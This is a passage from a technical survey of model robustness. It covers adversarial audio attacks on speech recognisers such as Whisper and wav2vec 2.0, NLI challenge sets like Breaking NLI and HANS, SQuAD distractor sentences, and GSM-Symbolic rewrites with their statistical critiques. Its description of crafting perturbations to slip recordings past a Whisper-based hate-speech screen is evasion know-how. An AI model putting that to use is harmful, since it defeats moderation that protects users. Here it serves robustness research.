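An attacker without access to a recogniser's parameters could build an example on a different recogniser and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target. This often works with images. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020) reviews attacks on speech systems and reports new experiments in which optimised examples almost never transferred. Transfer was very unlikely even between two recognisers trained separately with the same architecture, data, settings and initial random seeds.

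*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disputes that transfer depends mainly on how similar the two recognisers are. It suggests that the failed examples were fitted too closely to DeepSpeech, and cites an earlier attack that used a model of random noise to make its examples sturdier, which then transferred from one recogniser to a quite different one. *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, 2022) later identified six features of a recogniser that affect whether a chosen phrase transfers, including how it processes sound before the network, its use of a recurrent network, and the size of its vocabulary.

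Some newer recognisers, such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, use self-supervised learning, in which a network first learns from recordings without transcripts. *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* reports that targeted examples do transfer between recognisers of this type. The 2020 result therefore describes the recognisers of its time rather than a general property of speech.

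Audio altered to cause any wrong transcript also transfers to other recognisers more easily than audio altered to produce a chosen one. The clips that Tay and colleagues made to fool DeepSpeech raised the word error rate of four other recognisers, in one case from 0.35 to 0.85. Some of that increase may come from the added noise alone, since Tay and colleagues report no test with random noise of the same loudness.

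### Everyday noise and optimised noise

OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, trained on about 680,000 hours of transcribed audio, handles ordinary noise well. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) tested whether it handles noise optimised to cause transcription errors equally well. They used LibriSpeech clips to compare Whisper with a SpeechBrain recogniser trained only on LibriSpeech.

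They measured noise by its signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the energy of the speech and the noise over the whole clip instead of their peaks. At 0 dB, the noise is as strong as the speech. At 40 dB, it has a hundredth of the amplitude. These are the word error rates, in percent:

| Recogniser | Clean | White noise at 0 dB | Optimised noise at 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain (165 million parameters) | 2.4 | 89.1 | 63.2 |
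| Whisper small (244 million) | 2.0 | 52.0 | 61.5 |
| Whisper large (1.55 billion) | 1.6 | 32.6 | 34.1 |

Whisper small did far better than SpeechBrain under white noise but hardly better under optimised noise. Whisper's huge and varied training set seems to have protected it against random noise, but not much against noise designed to cause errors. Larger Whisper models did better under both kinds of noise. But even on Whisper large, optimised noise did as much damage as white noise with 100 times its amplitude, which was as strong as the speech.

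These attacks were untargeted and used full access to the model. Olivier and Raj also tried to make Whisper output one fixed sentence. They succeeded on 53% to 82% of clips for the multilingual versions and 76% to 100% for the English-only ones. Each model was tested on 17 clips, so one clip changes its rate by about six points. The published success criterion is also unclear, because it requires a signal-to-noise ratio above 30 dB but the average for Whisper large was 26.6 dB. The noise in some of the counted successes must therefore have been louder than the criterion allows.

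Because Whisper is robust to random noise, adding such noise to each recording before transcription can disrupt the optimised perturbation without making the audio unusable. For one of the smaller models, this defence reduced the error rate under attack at 35 dB from 90.3% to 35.6%, but raised the error rate on clean audio from 3.4% to 9.6%.

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison across more recognisers, using 114 kinds of perturbation. Of the nine English models in its main results, Whisper large had the best average score under everyday conditions, which included background noise, echoes, accents and meetings, and the large wav2vec 2.0 model had the worst. When noise was optimised separately for each recording, the same wav2vec 2.0 model had the smallest increase in word error rate, at 31.1 points, and Whisper large had the fourth-smallest, at 53.6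 points.

The change in rank is the meaningful result, because the sizes of the two sets of scores aren't comparable. The everyday scores are adjusted for how much each perturbation harms sound quality, so errors on mildly altered audio count for more, while the scores under attack are unadjusted increases in the error rate.

The ranking of these recognisers by robustness to adversarial noise also depends on how much the attacker can tailor the noise. When Shah and colleagues optimised a single perturbation to use on every recording, wav2vec 2.0 was again the worst of the nine, with a rise of 16.6 points compared with 6.2 for Whisper large. The lower figure for wav2vec 2.0 under tailored noise could also mean that the search for effective noise worked less well on it.

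### Two studies from June 2026

Later attacks need less access to the recogniser they are meant to fool. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used full access to Whisper small to build untargeted examples, then tried them on other recognisers. They altered a neural network's numerical description of the speech, rather than adding noise to the sound wave, and used a second network to turn the result back into sound.

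Altered audio clips raised Whisper small's word error rate from 4.75% to 75.43%. The same clips produced error rates of 53% on Whisper large, 42% on wav2vec 2.0 and 40% on HuBERT. Versions of Whisper small trained on adversarial audio as a defence still had error rates of 67% to 71%, while the strongest earlier attack in the comparison reached at most 39%. Defences designed against added noise evidently gave little protection against speech altered in another way.

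Ten volunteers heard no difference between the clean and altered clips in 86% of pairs. Their transcripts of the altered clips had a word error rate of 5.47%, so the original words were still the correct transcription. Liao and colleagues also played 100 altered utterances through a loudspeaker and recorded them with smartphones. The recogniser's word error rate on these recordings was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for clean speech recorded the same way. This is much stronger evidence about real playback than a simulated room can give, but the researchers call the test preliminary. It used three speakers and one indoor setting, and the study did not cover a broad range of commercial services.

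Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, studied live speech, where the attacker has to produce the noise before hearing the words it will cover. They trained a noise generator with full access to wav2vec 2.0 and gave it a language model's prediction of what the speaker would say next. In their best result, the noise raised the word error rate from 2% to 35.6%.

That figure assumes no delay between listening and adding the noise, but the system needed 0.6 seconds on average to produce three seconds of noise. In tests with a delay of half a second or a full second, the error rate was between 11% and 21%. The language model's predictions also helped much less when there was a delay. The full system averaged about 12 points more than a version without text when there was no delay, but only about 2.5 points more when there was one.

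The comparison attack, which had access to the whole recording, reached only 17%. An attacker with more information should be able to do at least as well as one with less, so this attack probably fell well short of the worst case.

The noise had a tenth of the speech's amplitude, ten times the proportion in the Whisper table above. Xie and colleagues tested only digital files, without human listeners. Their noise transferred partly to HuBERT, with error rates of up to 19%, but Whisper small stayed within about 1.5 points of its score on clean audio. Liao and colleagues' examples had transferred in the opposite direction, from Whisper to wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, so the attack method must matter as well as the pair of recognisers. Neither study tested whether audio altered to produce a chosen phrase on one recogniser would produce the same phrase on another.

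### From full access to a recogniser in use

Carlini and Wagner showed that, for each of their clips and phrases, at least one small perturbation makes DeepSpeech transcribe the clip as that phrase. This refutes any claim that DeepSpeech is reliable under all changes of that size, and no amount of testing with ordinary noise would have revealed the failure.

The proof is very weak evidence of how often ordinary users will meet such a failure. White noise at the same signal-to-noise ratio as Xie and colleagues' perturbations changed wav2vec 2.0's error rate by no more than 0.2 points. A harmful perturbation has to match the recording and the network closely, and background noise will almost never match both.

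How far the proof applies to deliberate attacks depends on how people use the recogniser. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) calls access to a model's parameters an unreasonable assumption for real settings. That is fair for a company's private recogniser that listens through a microphone. An attacker would need an example that was made on another model and still works after being played aloud in a room. In simulated rooms, Qin and colleagues' success rate fell from 100% to 0% before they optimised their examples for those conditions.

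But anyone can download Whisper. Olivier and Raj give the example of a website that uses it to screen uploaded recordings for hateful speech. An uploader has the model's parameters and plenty of time, and can submit a digital file directly to the recogniser. These are nearly the conditions of the laboratory test. If the website uses an unmodified copy of Whisper, the full-access results are a reasonable estimate of what a determined uploader could do.

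## Hand-built test sets aimed at one linguistic ability

To test for a particular ability, such as recognising that Peru and Mexico are different countries, researchers build a challenge set, in which every item depends on that ability. They usually write or generate the items without searching for ones that a given model gets wrong. Optimised noise, by contrast, can show that a speech recogniser fails, but researchers can't tell from the failure what the recogniser hasn't learned.

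### Replacing one word

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, built a challenge set for word meanings, now usually called Breaking NLI. They took premises from the training data of SNLI, the large collection of inference pairs that Bowman and colleagues published in 2015, and made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase in the premise:

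| Replacement | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | A little girl is very sad. | A little girl is very unhappy. | Entailment |
| Mutually exclusive term | The man is holding a saxophone. | The man is holding an electric guitar. | Contradiction |
| Narrower term | A couple drinking wine | A couple drinking champagne | Neutral |

They also used broader terms (hypernyms), which give entailments, and antonyms, which give contradictions. The neutral pairs were a by-product.

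Every replacement word already appeared in SNLI's training data, half of them in about 150 examples or more, so a model couldn't fail just because a word was new to it. A filter based on Wikipedia removed nonsense, such as replacing "Jordan" with "Syria" in a sentence about Michael Jordan. Three paid workers then judged whether the two sentences in each pair described the same event, whether the second added information, and whether it was incorrect or ungrammatical. A pair was discarded if even one worker reported a grammar problem, and a majority vote decided the label.

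This left 8,193 pairs. Glockner and colleagues estimate that people would get 94.1% of them right, compared with 87.7% on SNLI's own test set. The new pairs were easier for people but much harder for the models of the time (accuracy in percent):

| System | Training data | SNLI test | Breaking NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | SNLI | 84.7 | 51.9 |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | SNLI | 86.0 | 62.2 |
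| ESIM | SNLI | 87.9 | 65.6 |
| ESIM | SNLI and MultiNLI | 86.3 | 74.9 |
| KIM | SNLI, plus WordNet | 88.6 | 83.5 |

Decomposable Attention matches words across the two sentences and ignores word order, while ESIM reads the words in order. KIM is a version of ESIM that also uses information from WordNet about how words are related. MultiNLI is a collection like SNLI that covers more kinds of writing and speech.

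Because KIM is so similar to ESIM, its much smaller drop in accuracy is good evidence that ESIM lacked knowledge of word meanings. Potts points out that KIM had access to WordNet, which helped to create the test. But only one category, with 706 pairs, consists of antonyms taken from WordNet, and KIM scored lower on it (78.8%) than on the other antonyms (86.5%). Access to WordNet therefore probably doesn't explain much of KIM's lead.

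### Learning word pairs one at a time

Glockner and colleagues looked more closely at the contradictions. For each pair of swapped words, they counted the contradictions in SNLI's training data that had the first word in the premise and the second in the hypothesis. ESIM's accuracy rose steeply with that count:

| Training contradictions with the pair | 0 | 1–4 | 5–9 | 10–49 | 50–99 | 100 or more |
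|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM accuracy (%) | 40.2 | 70.6 | 91.4 | 92.1 | 97.5 | 98.5 |

ESIM could evidently learn that two words exclude each other, but mostly only if it had seen that particular pair in training. It scored 96.1% on colours, which are common in SNLI's image captions, and 3.3% on planets, which are rare there.

The word embeddings may have made this worse. "Mexico" and "Peru" occur in similar contexts, so their embeddings are similar too. Decomposable Attention, which can't adjust its embeddings during training, got 46.2% of contradictions right when the two words' embeddings were only moderately similar, but 20.2% when they were almost identical.

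The gaps must depend on the design of the network as well as the number of training examples, because two networks with the same training data and the same total score had quite different gaps. In *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders*, Talman, Yli-Jyrä and Tiedemann (2018) trained InferSent on SNLI alone. It scored 65.6% overall on Breaking NLI, the same as ESIM. But InferSent scored 77.2% on countries, where ESIM scored 25.4%, and 51.6% on the main group of antonyms, where ESIM scored 70.4%.

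### Seven labels in eight are "contradiction"

Of the 8,193 pairs, 7,164 are contradictions, 982 are entailments and 47 are neutral. A program that printed "contradiction" every time would therefore score

$$\frac{7164}{8193} = 87.4\%$$

This beats every system in the 2018 paper, including KIM and a simple rule that looked up the two swapped words in WordNet (85.8%). On SNLI's test set, where the three labels are almost equally common, the same program would score 33%. Glockner and colleagues warn that this bias makes their set unsuitable for training or as a main test of inference, and recommend using it alongside the original test.

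The bias doesn't invalidate the main finding. ESIM scored 87.9% on SNLI, so it wasn't giving every pair the same label, and its errors on countries still count. But a model can raise its total score on Breaking NLI just by answering "contradiction" more often when two sentences differ by one word.

One can reduce this problem by averaging a model's accuracy on the 894 synonym pairs, which are mostly entailments, with its accuracy on the other 7,299 pairs, which are nearly all contradictions. ESIM got 99.7% of the synonym pairs right and about 61% of the rest (calculated from its total), for an average of 81%. KIM averages 87%, the WordNet rule averages 79%, and the program that always prints "contradiction" drops to about 49%. KIM still scores highest, which supports missing word knowledge as an explanation, but ESIM now scores slightly higher than the WordNet rule instead of 20 points lower.

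Many of the contradiction labels also depend on a convention. Under SNLI's instructions, workers assume that both sentences describe the same event. "The president visited Alabama" therefore contradicts "The president visited Mississippi", although a president can visit both. In older inference datasets, which didn't use this assumption, the pair would be neutral. Similarly, a man can hold a saxophone and an electric guitar at once, so someone who knows what all the words mean but hasn't learned the convention could reasonably answer "neutral" and be marked wrong. The workers also agreed less about contradictions than about entailments, with scores of 0.61 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

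Glockner and colleagues suspect that ESIM scored almost perfectly on synonyms because it answered "entailment" when the two sentences shared almost all their words. The score therefore probably doesn't show that ESIM had learned the synonyms. Relying on word overlap would also make it fail on contradictions with unfamiliar word pairs, so Breaking NLI can't fully separate a gap in vocabulary from reliance on overlap.

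### Shortcuts based on shared words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested that habit directly. In their challenge set, HANS, every word of the hypothesis already appears in the premise, so a model needs no new vocabulary. It does need to work out who did what. The set targets three shortcuts, each a special case of the one before:

| Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
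|---|---|---|
| Made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| An unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| A complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

These shortcuts usually work on ordinary data. In MultiNLI's training set, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs that fit the first shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could learn to treat them as a separate case.

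HANS avoids the imbalance of Breaking NLI. McCoy and colleagues wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. They counted "neutral" and "contradiction" as the same answer, because the difference was often unclear for these sentences. The hypothesis follows from the premise in half of the templates, so a program that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

They trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, which scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test. When the hypothesis followed from the premise, BERT got between 95% and 99% of the HANS pairs right, depending on the shortcut. When it didn't, BERT got 16%, 4% and 16% right. So BERT was almost always answering "entailment", though its overall average of about 55% would look like guessing on its own. The other three models scored 14% or lower on every group where the shortcut fails.

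Some HANS sentences, such as "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived," are also hard for people. Online workers averaged 76% accuracy, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed (75%) or not (77%), so the shortcuts don't seem to explain their mistakes.

### Larger pre-trained models

Chien and Kalita (2019), in *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, ran two sizes of BERT on both challenge sets after training them on MultiNLI. The last three columns cover only the HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer (accuracy in percent):

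| Model | MultiNLI | Breaking NLI | Shared words | Unbroken run | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 76.8 | 65.6 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| BERT base | 84.2 | 92.2 | 54.7 | 9.5 | 4.9 |
| BERT large | 85.8 | 94.2 | 83.4 | 31.4 | 44.7 |

Always answering "contradiction" on Breaking NLI scores 87.4%. Both sizes of BERT beat that, and the larger one matched estimated human accuracy. Chien and Kalita credit BERT's pre-training on a huge and varied body of text. That is probably the main reason, but the comparison with ESIM isn't quite fair, because ESIM's 65.6% comes from the version trained on SNLI alone, and adding MultiNLI had raised its score by 9 points.

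The two sizes of BERT differ by less than two points on MultiNLI, the standard test, and by two points on Breaking NLI, but by 40 points on the HANS column where the smaller one did worst. Even the larger BERT got none of the pairs right when the premise began with "unless" or a similar word and the hypothesis was its main clause. For example, "Unless the bankers called the professor, the lawyers shouted" doesn't establish that the lawyers shouted.

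HANS scores can also differ greatly between copies of one model. McCoy and colleagues' BERT was the same size as the smaller one here, was trained on the same inference data and had almost the same MultiNLI score. But it got only 16% right in the "shared words" column, compared with 54.7% for the smaller BERT here. A single HANS result describes one trained copy, so a tester comparing two designs should train several copies of each.

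By May 2020, top scores on Breaking NLI were so high that they left little room to distinguish strong models. Potts's slides report that RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, scored 97%, although it identified only 7 of the 47 neutral pairs.

None of these figures comes from a current language model. Anyone testing one on Breaking NLI would have to explain the same-event convention in the prompt. Both test sets have also been public for years, so a model could have seen the items and their labels during training.

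### Contrast sets and templates

HANS and Breaking NLI were published after models had been trained on the datasets these papers criticise. Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators write a contrast set themselves, using small edits that mostly change the correct answer, and release it with the dataset.

The edits are meant to expose models that rely on accidental patterns in a dataset. In SNLI, for instance, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in entailments, so a model can use them to guess the label. An edit that changes the answer but keeps most of the sentence also keeps most of these cues, which now point to the wrong answer.

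In one item from a task about the order of events, the original sentence is "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", so NASA picked her before the progression began. The edited version replaces "once" with "before", which reverses the order. A model that ignores the changed word will give the same answer for both versions and get one wrong.

Gardner and colleagues' strictest score counts a group as correct only if every answer in it is right, so a model that always gives the same label fails every group that contains two different labels. If Breaking NLI had paired each contradiction with an entailment from the same premise and scored the pairs this way, a model that always answered "contradiction" would have scored zero.

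Across ten datasets, the 2020 models did worse on the contrast sets than on the original tests, by up to 25%. An expert could write about 1,000 edits in roughly a week, though the time varied widely. The method needs experts because a program that could make such edits reliably would usually have to be able to do the task already. Breaking NLI could generate its pairs automatically only because word lists supplied the answer. Gardner and colleagues stress that a contrast set can show that a model is wrong near an item but can't confirm that it is right everywhere near it, since no set includes every possible edit.

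CheckList, the method Ribeiro and colleagues used to test commercial sentiment-analysis programs, is designed to produce many tests for a list of abilities with little effort. The tester picks an ability, such as handling negation, and writes a template with slots. An invented example is "The [food, service, film] wasn't [good, great]". It gives six sentences, and a program should rate them all as negative. Other CheckList tests, such as swapping place names or adding insults, can be run without knowing the correct rating. Google's program often failed both of these in 2020.

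A template can produce thousands of sentences, but they share a structure, so a model often passes or fails nearly all of them together. McCoy and colleagues' BERT got 0% on 1,000 HANS pairs with the subject and object swapped, and 0% on another 1,000 with misleading passives. HANS is therefore closer to 30 tests than to 30,000, and a margin of error based on the number of pairs would be far too small.

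### Retraining on a few challenge items

A model can fail a challenge set because its training data contained too few examples of that kind, or because it can't easily learn the ability at all. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell these causes apart. They briefly train the model further (fine-tuning) on at most 1,000 challenge items, stopping when its accuracy on separate items from the original dataset no longer improves. Then they retest it on the original test set and the unused challenge items.

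Let $A_o$ and $A_c$ be the model's accuracy on the original and challenge tests before this extra training, and $A_c'$ its accuracy on the challenge test afterwards. The share of the gap that closes is

$$\frac{A_c' - A_c}{A_o - A_c}$$

A model that scores 80% on the original test and 50% on the challenge test has a gap of 30 points. If it scores 77% on the challenge test after the extra training, 90% of the gap has closed. Liu and colleagues read the possible results as follows:

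| After the extra training | Suggested reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The gap closes and the original score holds | The original training data lacked such examples | Adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis |
| Neither score changes much | The model has a weakness that a few examples can't fix | Spelling errors |
| The original score falls | The challenge data conflict with the original data, perhaps because of a different mix of labels or an accidental cue | Comparing quantities |

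All three examples come from a set of inference "stress tests" that other researchers had published in 2018. ESIM needed only 100 challenge items to close more than 90% of the gap on the "and true is true" test. Neither ESIM nor Decomposable Attention recovered much on the spelling-error test, and a version of ESIM that also took individual letters as input did no better.

The number test shows why a closed gap needs further investigation. ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 items, which is far too few to learn arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three rules about the phrases "more than" and "less than" could label 82% of the items correctly without using the numbers. The rules label an item "neutral" if the hypothesis contains either phrase, "entailment" if only the premise does, and "contradiction" if neither does. ESIM had probably learned something similar, which would also explain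 why its score on ordinary inference pairs fell.

A reading comprehension model showed the same pattern on passages with an added distractor. After training on 400 items, it closed over 60% of the gap but did worse on normal passages, probably because the distractor was always the last sentence, so the model learned to ignore whatever came last.

Liu and colleagues call an unchanged gap a sign of a "fundamental weakness", which seems too strong for the spelling result. Translation systems became much better at handling misspelt text after training on large amounts of it, so 1,000 items may have been too few. Decomposable Attention's result on HANS is a clearer case of a fundamental weakness. The model ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "The doctor paid the actor" from "The actor paid the doctor". When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to its training data, it still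 got only 26% right on the "shared words" pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow.

Testers also learn little from the method when one label dominates the challenge set, as in Breaking NLI, because the model can close the gap by learning to give that label. They could avoid this problem by retraining on equal numbers of entailments and contradictions and reporting the results for each label separately.

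Later studies have also found that retraining on challenge items can lower a model's score on the original test. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) retrained RoBERTa-large on 100 to 300 altered items from a table-reading task. The model improved on the altered items but got worse on the original tests. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) uses challenge items to fix a model's weaknesses rather than to diagnose them. It looks for a version of the method that suits question answering, where retraining may fit a model to the quirks of the challenge set.

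A tester can check for that kind of overfitting by leaving some types of challenge item out of the retraining. McCoy and colleagues did this with HANS. After training on examples from all 30 templates, BERT scored 100% on every group of HANS pairs and did no worse on MultiNLI. They then repeated the training, leaving out six templates at a time. BERT's score on pairs with the subject and object swapped rose from 0% to 100% even though it had not trained on that template, so it had learned something general about word order.

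Passive sentences gave the opposite result. When the only passives in the training data were ones whose hypothesis didn't follow, BERT's accuracy on passives whose hypothesis did follow dropped from 100% to 0%. BERT had apparently learned that a hypothesis never follows from a passive premise. Another group's test set used comparisons, such as a sentence saying that a cat is not nastier than a dog. On the misleading pairs in that set, the full HANS training raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

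## Distracting sentences and rewritten problems

HANS uses new sentence pairs to detect when a model relies on shared words. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang ran a similar test on an existing benchmark, SQuAD, a collection of questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. They added to each paragraph a distracting sentence that shares many words with the question.

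### Writing a distractor

One SQuAD question is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" AddSent, the paper's main procedure, turns it into a distractor as follows:

1. A program changes what the question asks about. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with words that have similar embeddings. The result is "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
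2. The program looks up a false answer of the right type in a fixed list. Here it picks "Central Park".
3. Some 50 handwritten grammar rules combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five online workers each correct the statement, and three more reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.
5. The program adds each surviving version to the end of the passage in turn and keeps the one that makes the model answer worst.

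The last step makes AddSent a worst-case test over at most five sentences. Jia and Liang also ran AddOneSent, which adds an approved sentence at random, so the choice doesn't depend on the model.

Across sixteen published models, AddSent lowered the average F1 score from 75.4 to 36.4. In the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the new wrong answers came from the added sentence. AddAny, which can add gibberish, reduced the average score of those four models to 6.7.

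People did far better than the models. Their score fell from 92.6 to 79.5 with AddSent, but only to 89.2 with AddOneSent. People make occasional mistakes on any passage, and AddSent counts more of them because it keeps the worst of up to five results. Only 27.3% of people's new errors came from the added sentence. Jia and Liang also checked 100 passages that had fooled one of the models and found just one in which the added sentence could be read as answering the question. In that passage, the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which didn't change the meaning enough.

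The models seem to have been matching words in the question to words in the passage. When one model answered correctly despite the distractor, the original passage repeated four consecutive words of the question 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.0% when the distractor misled it. That model also did better on short questions, where changing one word leaves the distractor with little in common with the question. Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability, meaning that the models were not sensitive enough to a word that changed what a sentence was about. An image classifier that changes its answer because of invisible noise has the opposite problem.

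Training on distractors helped much less than it first appeared to. After Jia and Liang retrained the BiDAF model on them, its AddSent score rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the distractor to the start of the passage and used a new list of false answers. The retrained model scored 39.2 on this version, compared with 34.3 for the original model. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence, like the model that Liu and colleagues retrained on distractors, and to reject the usual false answers.

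### Later models on the same test

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, gathered later F1 scores, partly because researchers kept citing the 2017 failures as if they described newer models:

| Model | Year | Original SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

ReasoNet was the best of the sixteen models on the original questions. BERT-Base beat it by 6 points on those questions and by 25 points on AddSent, so better general accuracy can't explain most of the gain on AddSent. Unlike ReasoNet, BERT and XLNet had the advantage of pre-training.

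General accuracy can explain smaller differences, though. In *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019), a version of BERT trained to withstand tiny, deliberately harmful changes to its internal numbers had the best AddSent score in the comparison. The paper attributes this largely to the model's higher score on normal passages, so the training gave it little extra protection against the distracting sentences that AddSent inserts.

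XLNet still lost 20 points to AddSent, and in 2021 Bowman knew of no scores for more recent models.

### Arithmetic problems from templates

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) later applied the same idea to GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They inserted irrelevant sentences into the problems to make a test called GSM-IC, and found that such sentences can make language models less accurate.

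Because GSM8K is public and popular, a model may also have seen its problems and answers during training. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tried to get round this in *GSM-Symbolic* by generating new versions of 100 of its problems. In one of the originals, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys, and the model has to work out how many balls were in the tube.

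A template replaces the numbers with variables. With $x$ blocks, $y$ animals, $z$ rings and a total of $T$, the answer is

$$T - x - y - z$$

For the original numbers, this is $62 - 31 - 8 - 9 = 14$. A program then draws new names and numbers that satisfy the template's conditions, such as a whole-number answer. It might draw 60 blocks, 45 animals, 72 rings and a total of 300, which makes the answer 123. The steps are the same, but a model that repeats a memorised answer of 14 would be wrong.

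Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 versions of each problem, which gave them 50 new test sets of 100 questions. They read ten versions from each template and looked again at any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

A further test, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that looks relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is $44 + 58 + 88 = 190$, since small kiwis still count. Both o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, and the much smaller Llama3-8B subtracted the five and answered 185.

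These are the scores for seven of the 25 models, in percent. The GSM-Symbolic column includes the standard deviation across the 50 test sets:

| Model | Original 100 | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-NoOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 ± 2.9 | 18.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 ± 3.4 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9b | 87.0 | 79.1 ± 3.0 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 ± 2.9 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 ± 1.9 | 63.1 |
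| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 ± 1.6 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 ± 1.8 | 77.4 |

New names and numbers lowered these models' scores by at most 8 points, and two models scored slightly higher. The irrelevant clause lowered every model's score far more. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded from both results that language models of the time imitated reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning. However, the evidence is much stronger for one drop than for the other, and the two drops may have different causes.

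### Whether new numbers lowered the scores

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested each drop by comparing the average of the 50 new scores with the single score on the original problems. If $\bar{s}$ is that average, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $s_0$ the original score, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{s} - s_0}{\sigma / \sqrt{50}}$$

For Phi-3.5-mini, the test statistic is $(82.1 - 88.0)/(3.38/7.07)$, or about −12, which looks overwhelming. Most of the models passed this test, but GPT-4o and Llama3-8B did not.

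*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) objects that the formula treats the original score as exact, although it comes from only 100 questions, each in a single version. A score of 88 out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 80% to 93%, a range that includes 82.1%. When Ivanova and colleagues allowed for error in both scores, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new problems, and one did better. As a group, the models showed weak signs of a decline.

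Two of those four results may also be spurious. In the published results table, Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version have different scores on the original problems but identical scores and standard deviations on GSM-Symbolic. The same is true of Llama3-8b, the model that appeared to improve. Somebody may have copied figures from one row to another.

On the other hand, the test that Ivanova and colleagues used is too cautious, because it treats the old and new questions as unrelated. They come from the same 100 templates, so a model that finds one version hard will probably find the others hard too. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and used a method that takes this into account. For a question from template $t$, they modelled the probability $p$ of a correct answer as

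$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = a + u_t + b\,V$$

where $V$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and $u_t$ captures how hard the template is. A negative $b$ means that the model does worse on new versions of equally hard problems.

Eight of the 20 models showed a significant effect. Gemma-7b was not among them, and Llama3-8b now counted as having got worse, which fits the suspicion of a copying mistake. Twenty tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false alarm on average, so eight significant results are good evidence that some models really did worse, though not that all of them did.

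If the original problems were no different from the new ones, a model's score on them should look like another draw from its scores on the 50 new test sets. Gemma2-9b's original score is 2.6 standard deviations above the average of its new scores, which would be unusual for such a draw. Phi-3.5-mini's is 1.7 above, and GPT-4o's is almost exactly average.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. They accept that most of the drops are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. In their view, a system that truly understands a problem should get every renamed version right if it gets the original right, and every version wrong if it doesn't:

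$$\Pr(\text{renamed version right} \mid \text{original right}) = 1$$

Gemma2-9b failed this test even when only the names changed, so harder arithmetic can't be the reason. The reply is fair, but inconsistency between versions is a different finding from a drop in the average score, and only a drop would suggest that a model had an advantage on the originals.

How consistent people are also matters. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that one wouldn't expect this much variation from a schoolchild who understood the mathematics, and that people make very few slips on such problems if they can write down their working, but they report no measurements of this. Jia and Liang reported human scores, which made it possible to see how much of the drop they found came from ordinary mistakes.

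Chance could also explain much of the spread between test sets. If a model gets each of 100 questions right with probability $p$, independently, the standard deviation of its score is $\sqrt{100\,p(1-p)}$. For Phi-3.5-mini, this gives 3.8, slightly more than the 3.4 observed. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the wider spread on harder problems as a sign that pattern-matching was becoming more difficult, but this formula predicts a wider spread whenever accuracy falls towards 50%.

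### Memory, arithmetic and distraction

A lower score on a rewritten problem can have at least three causes, each of which calls for its own control:

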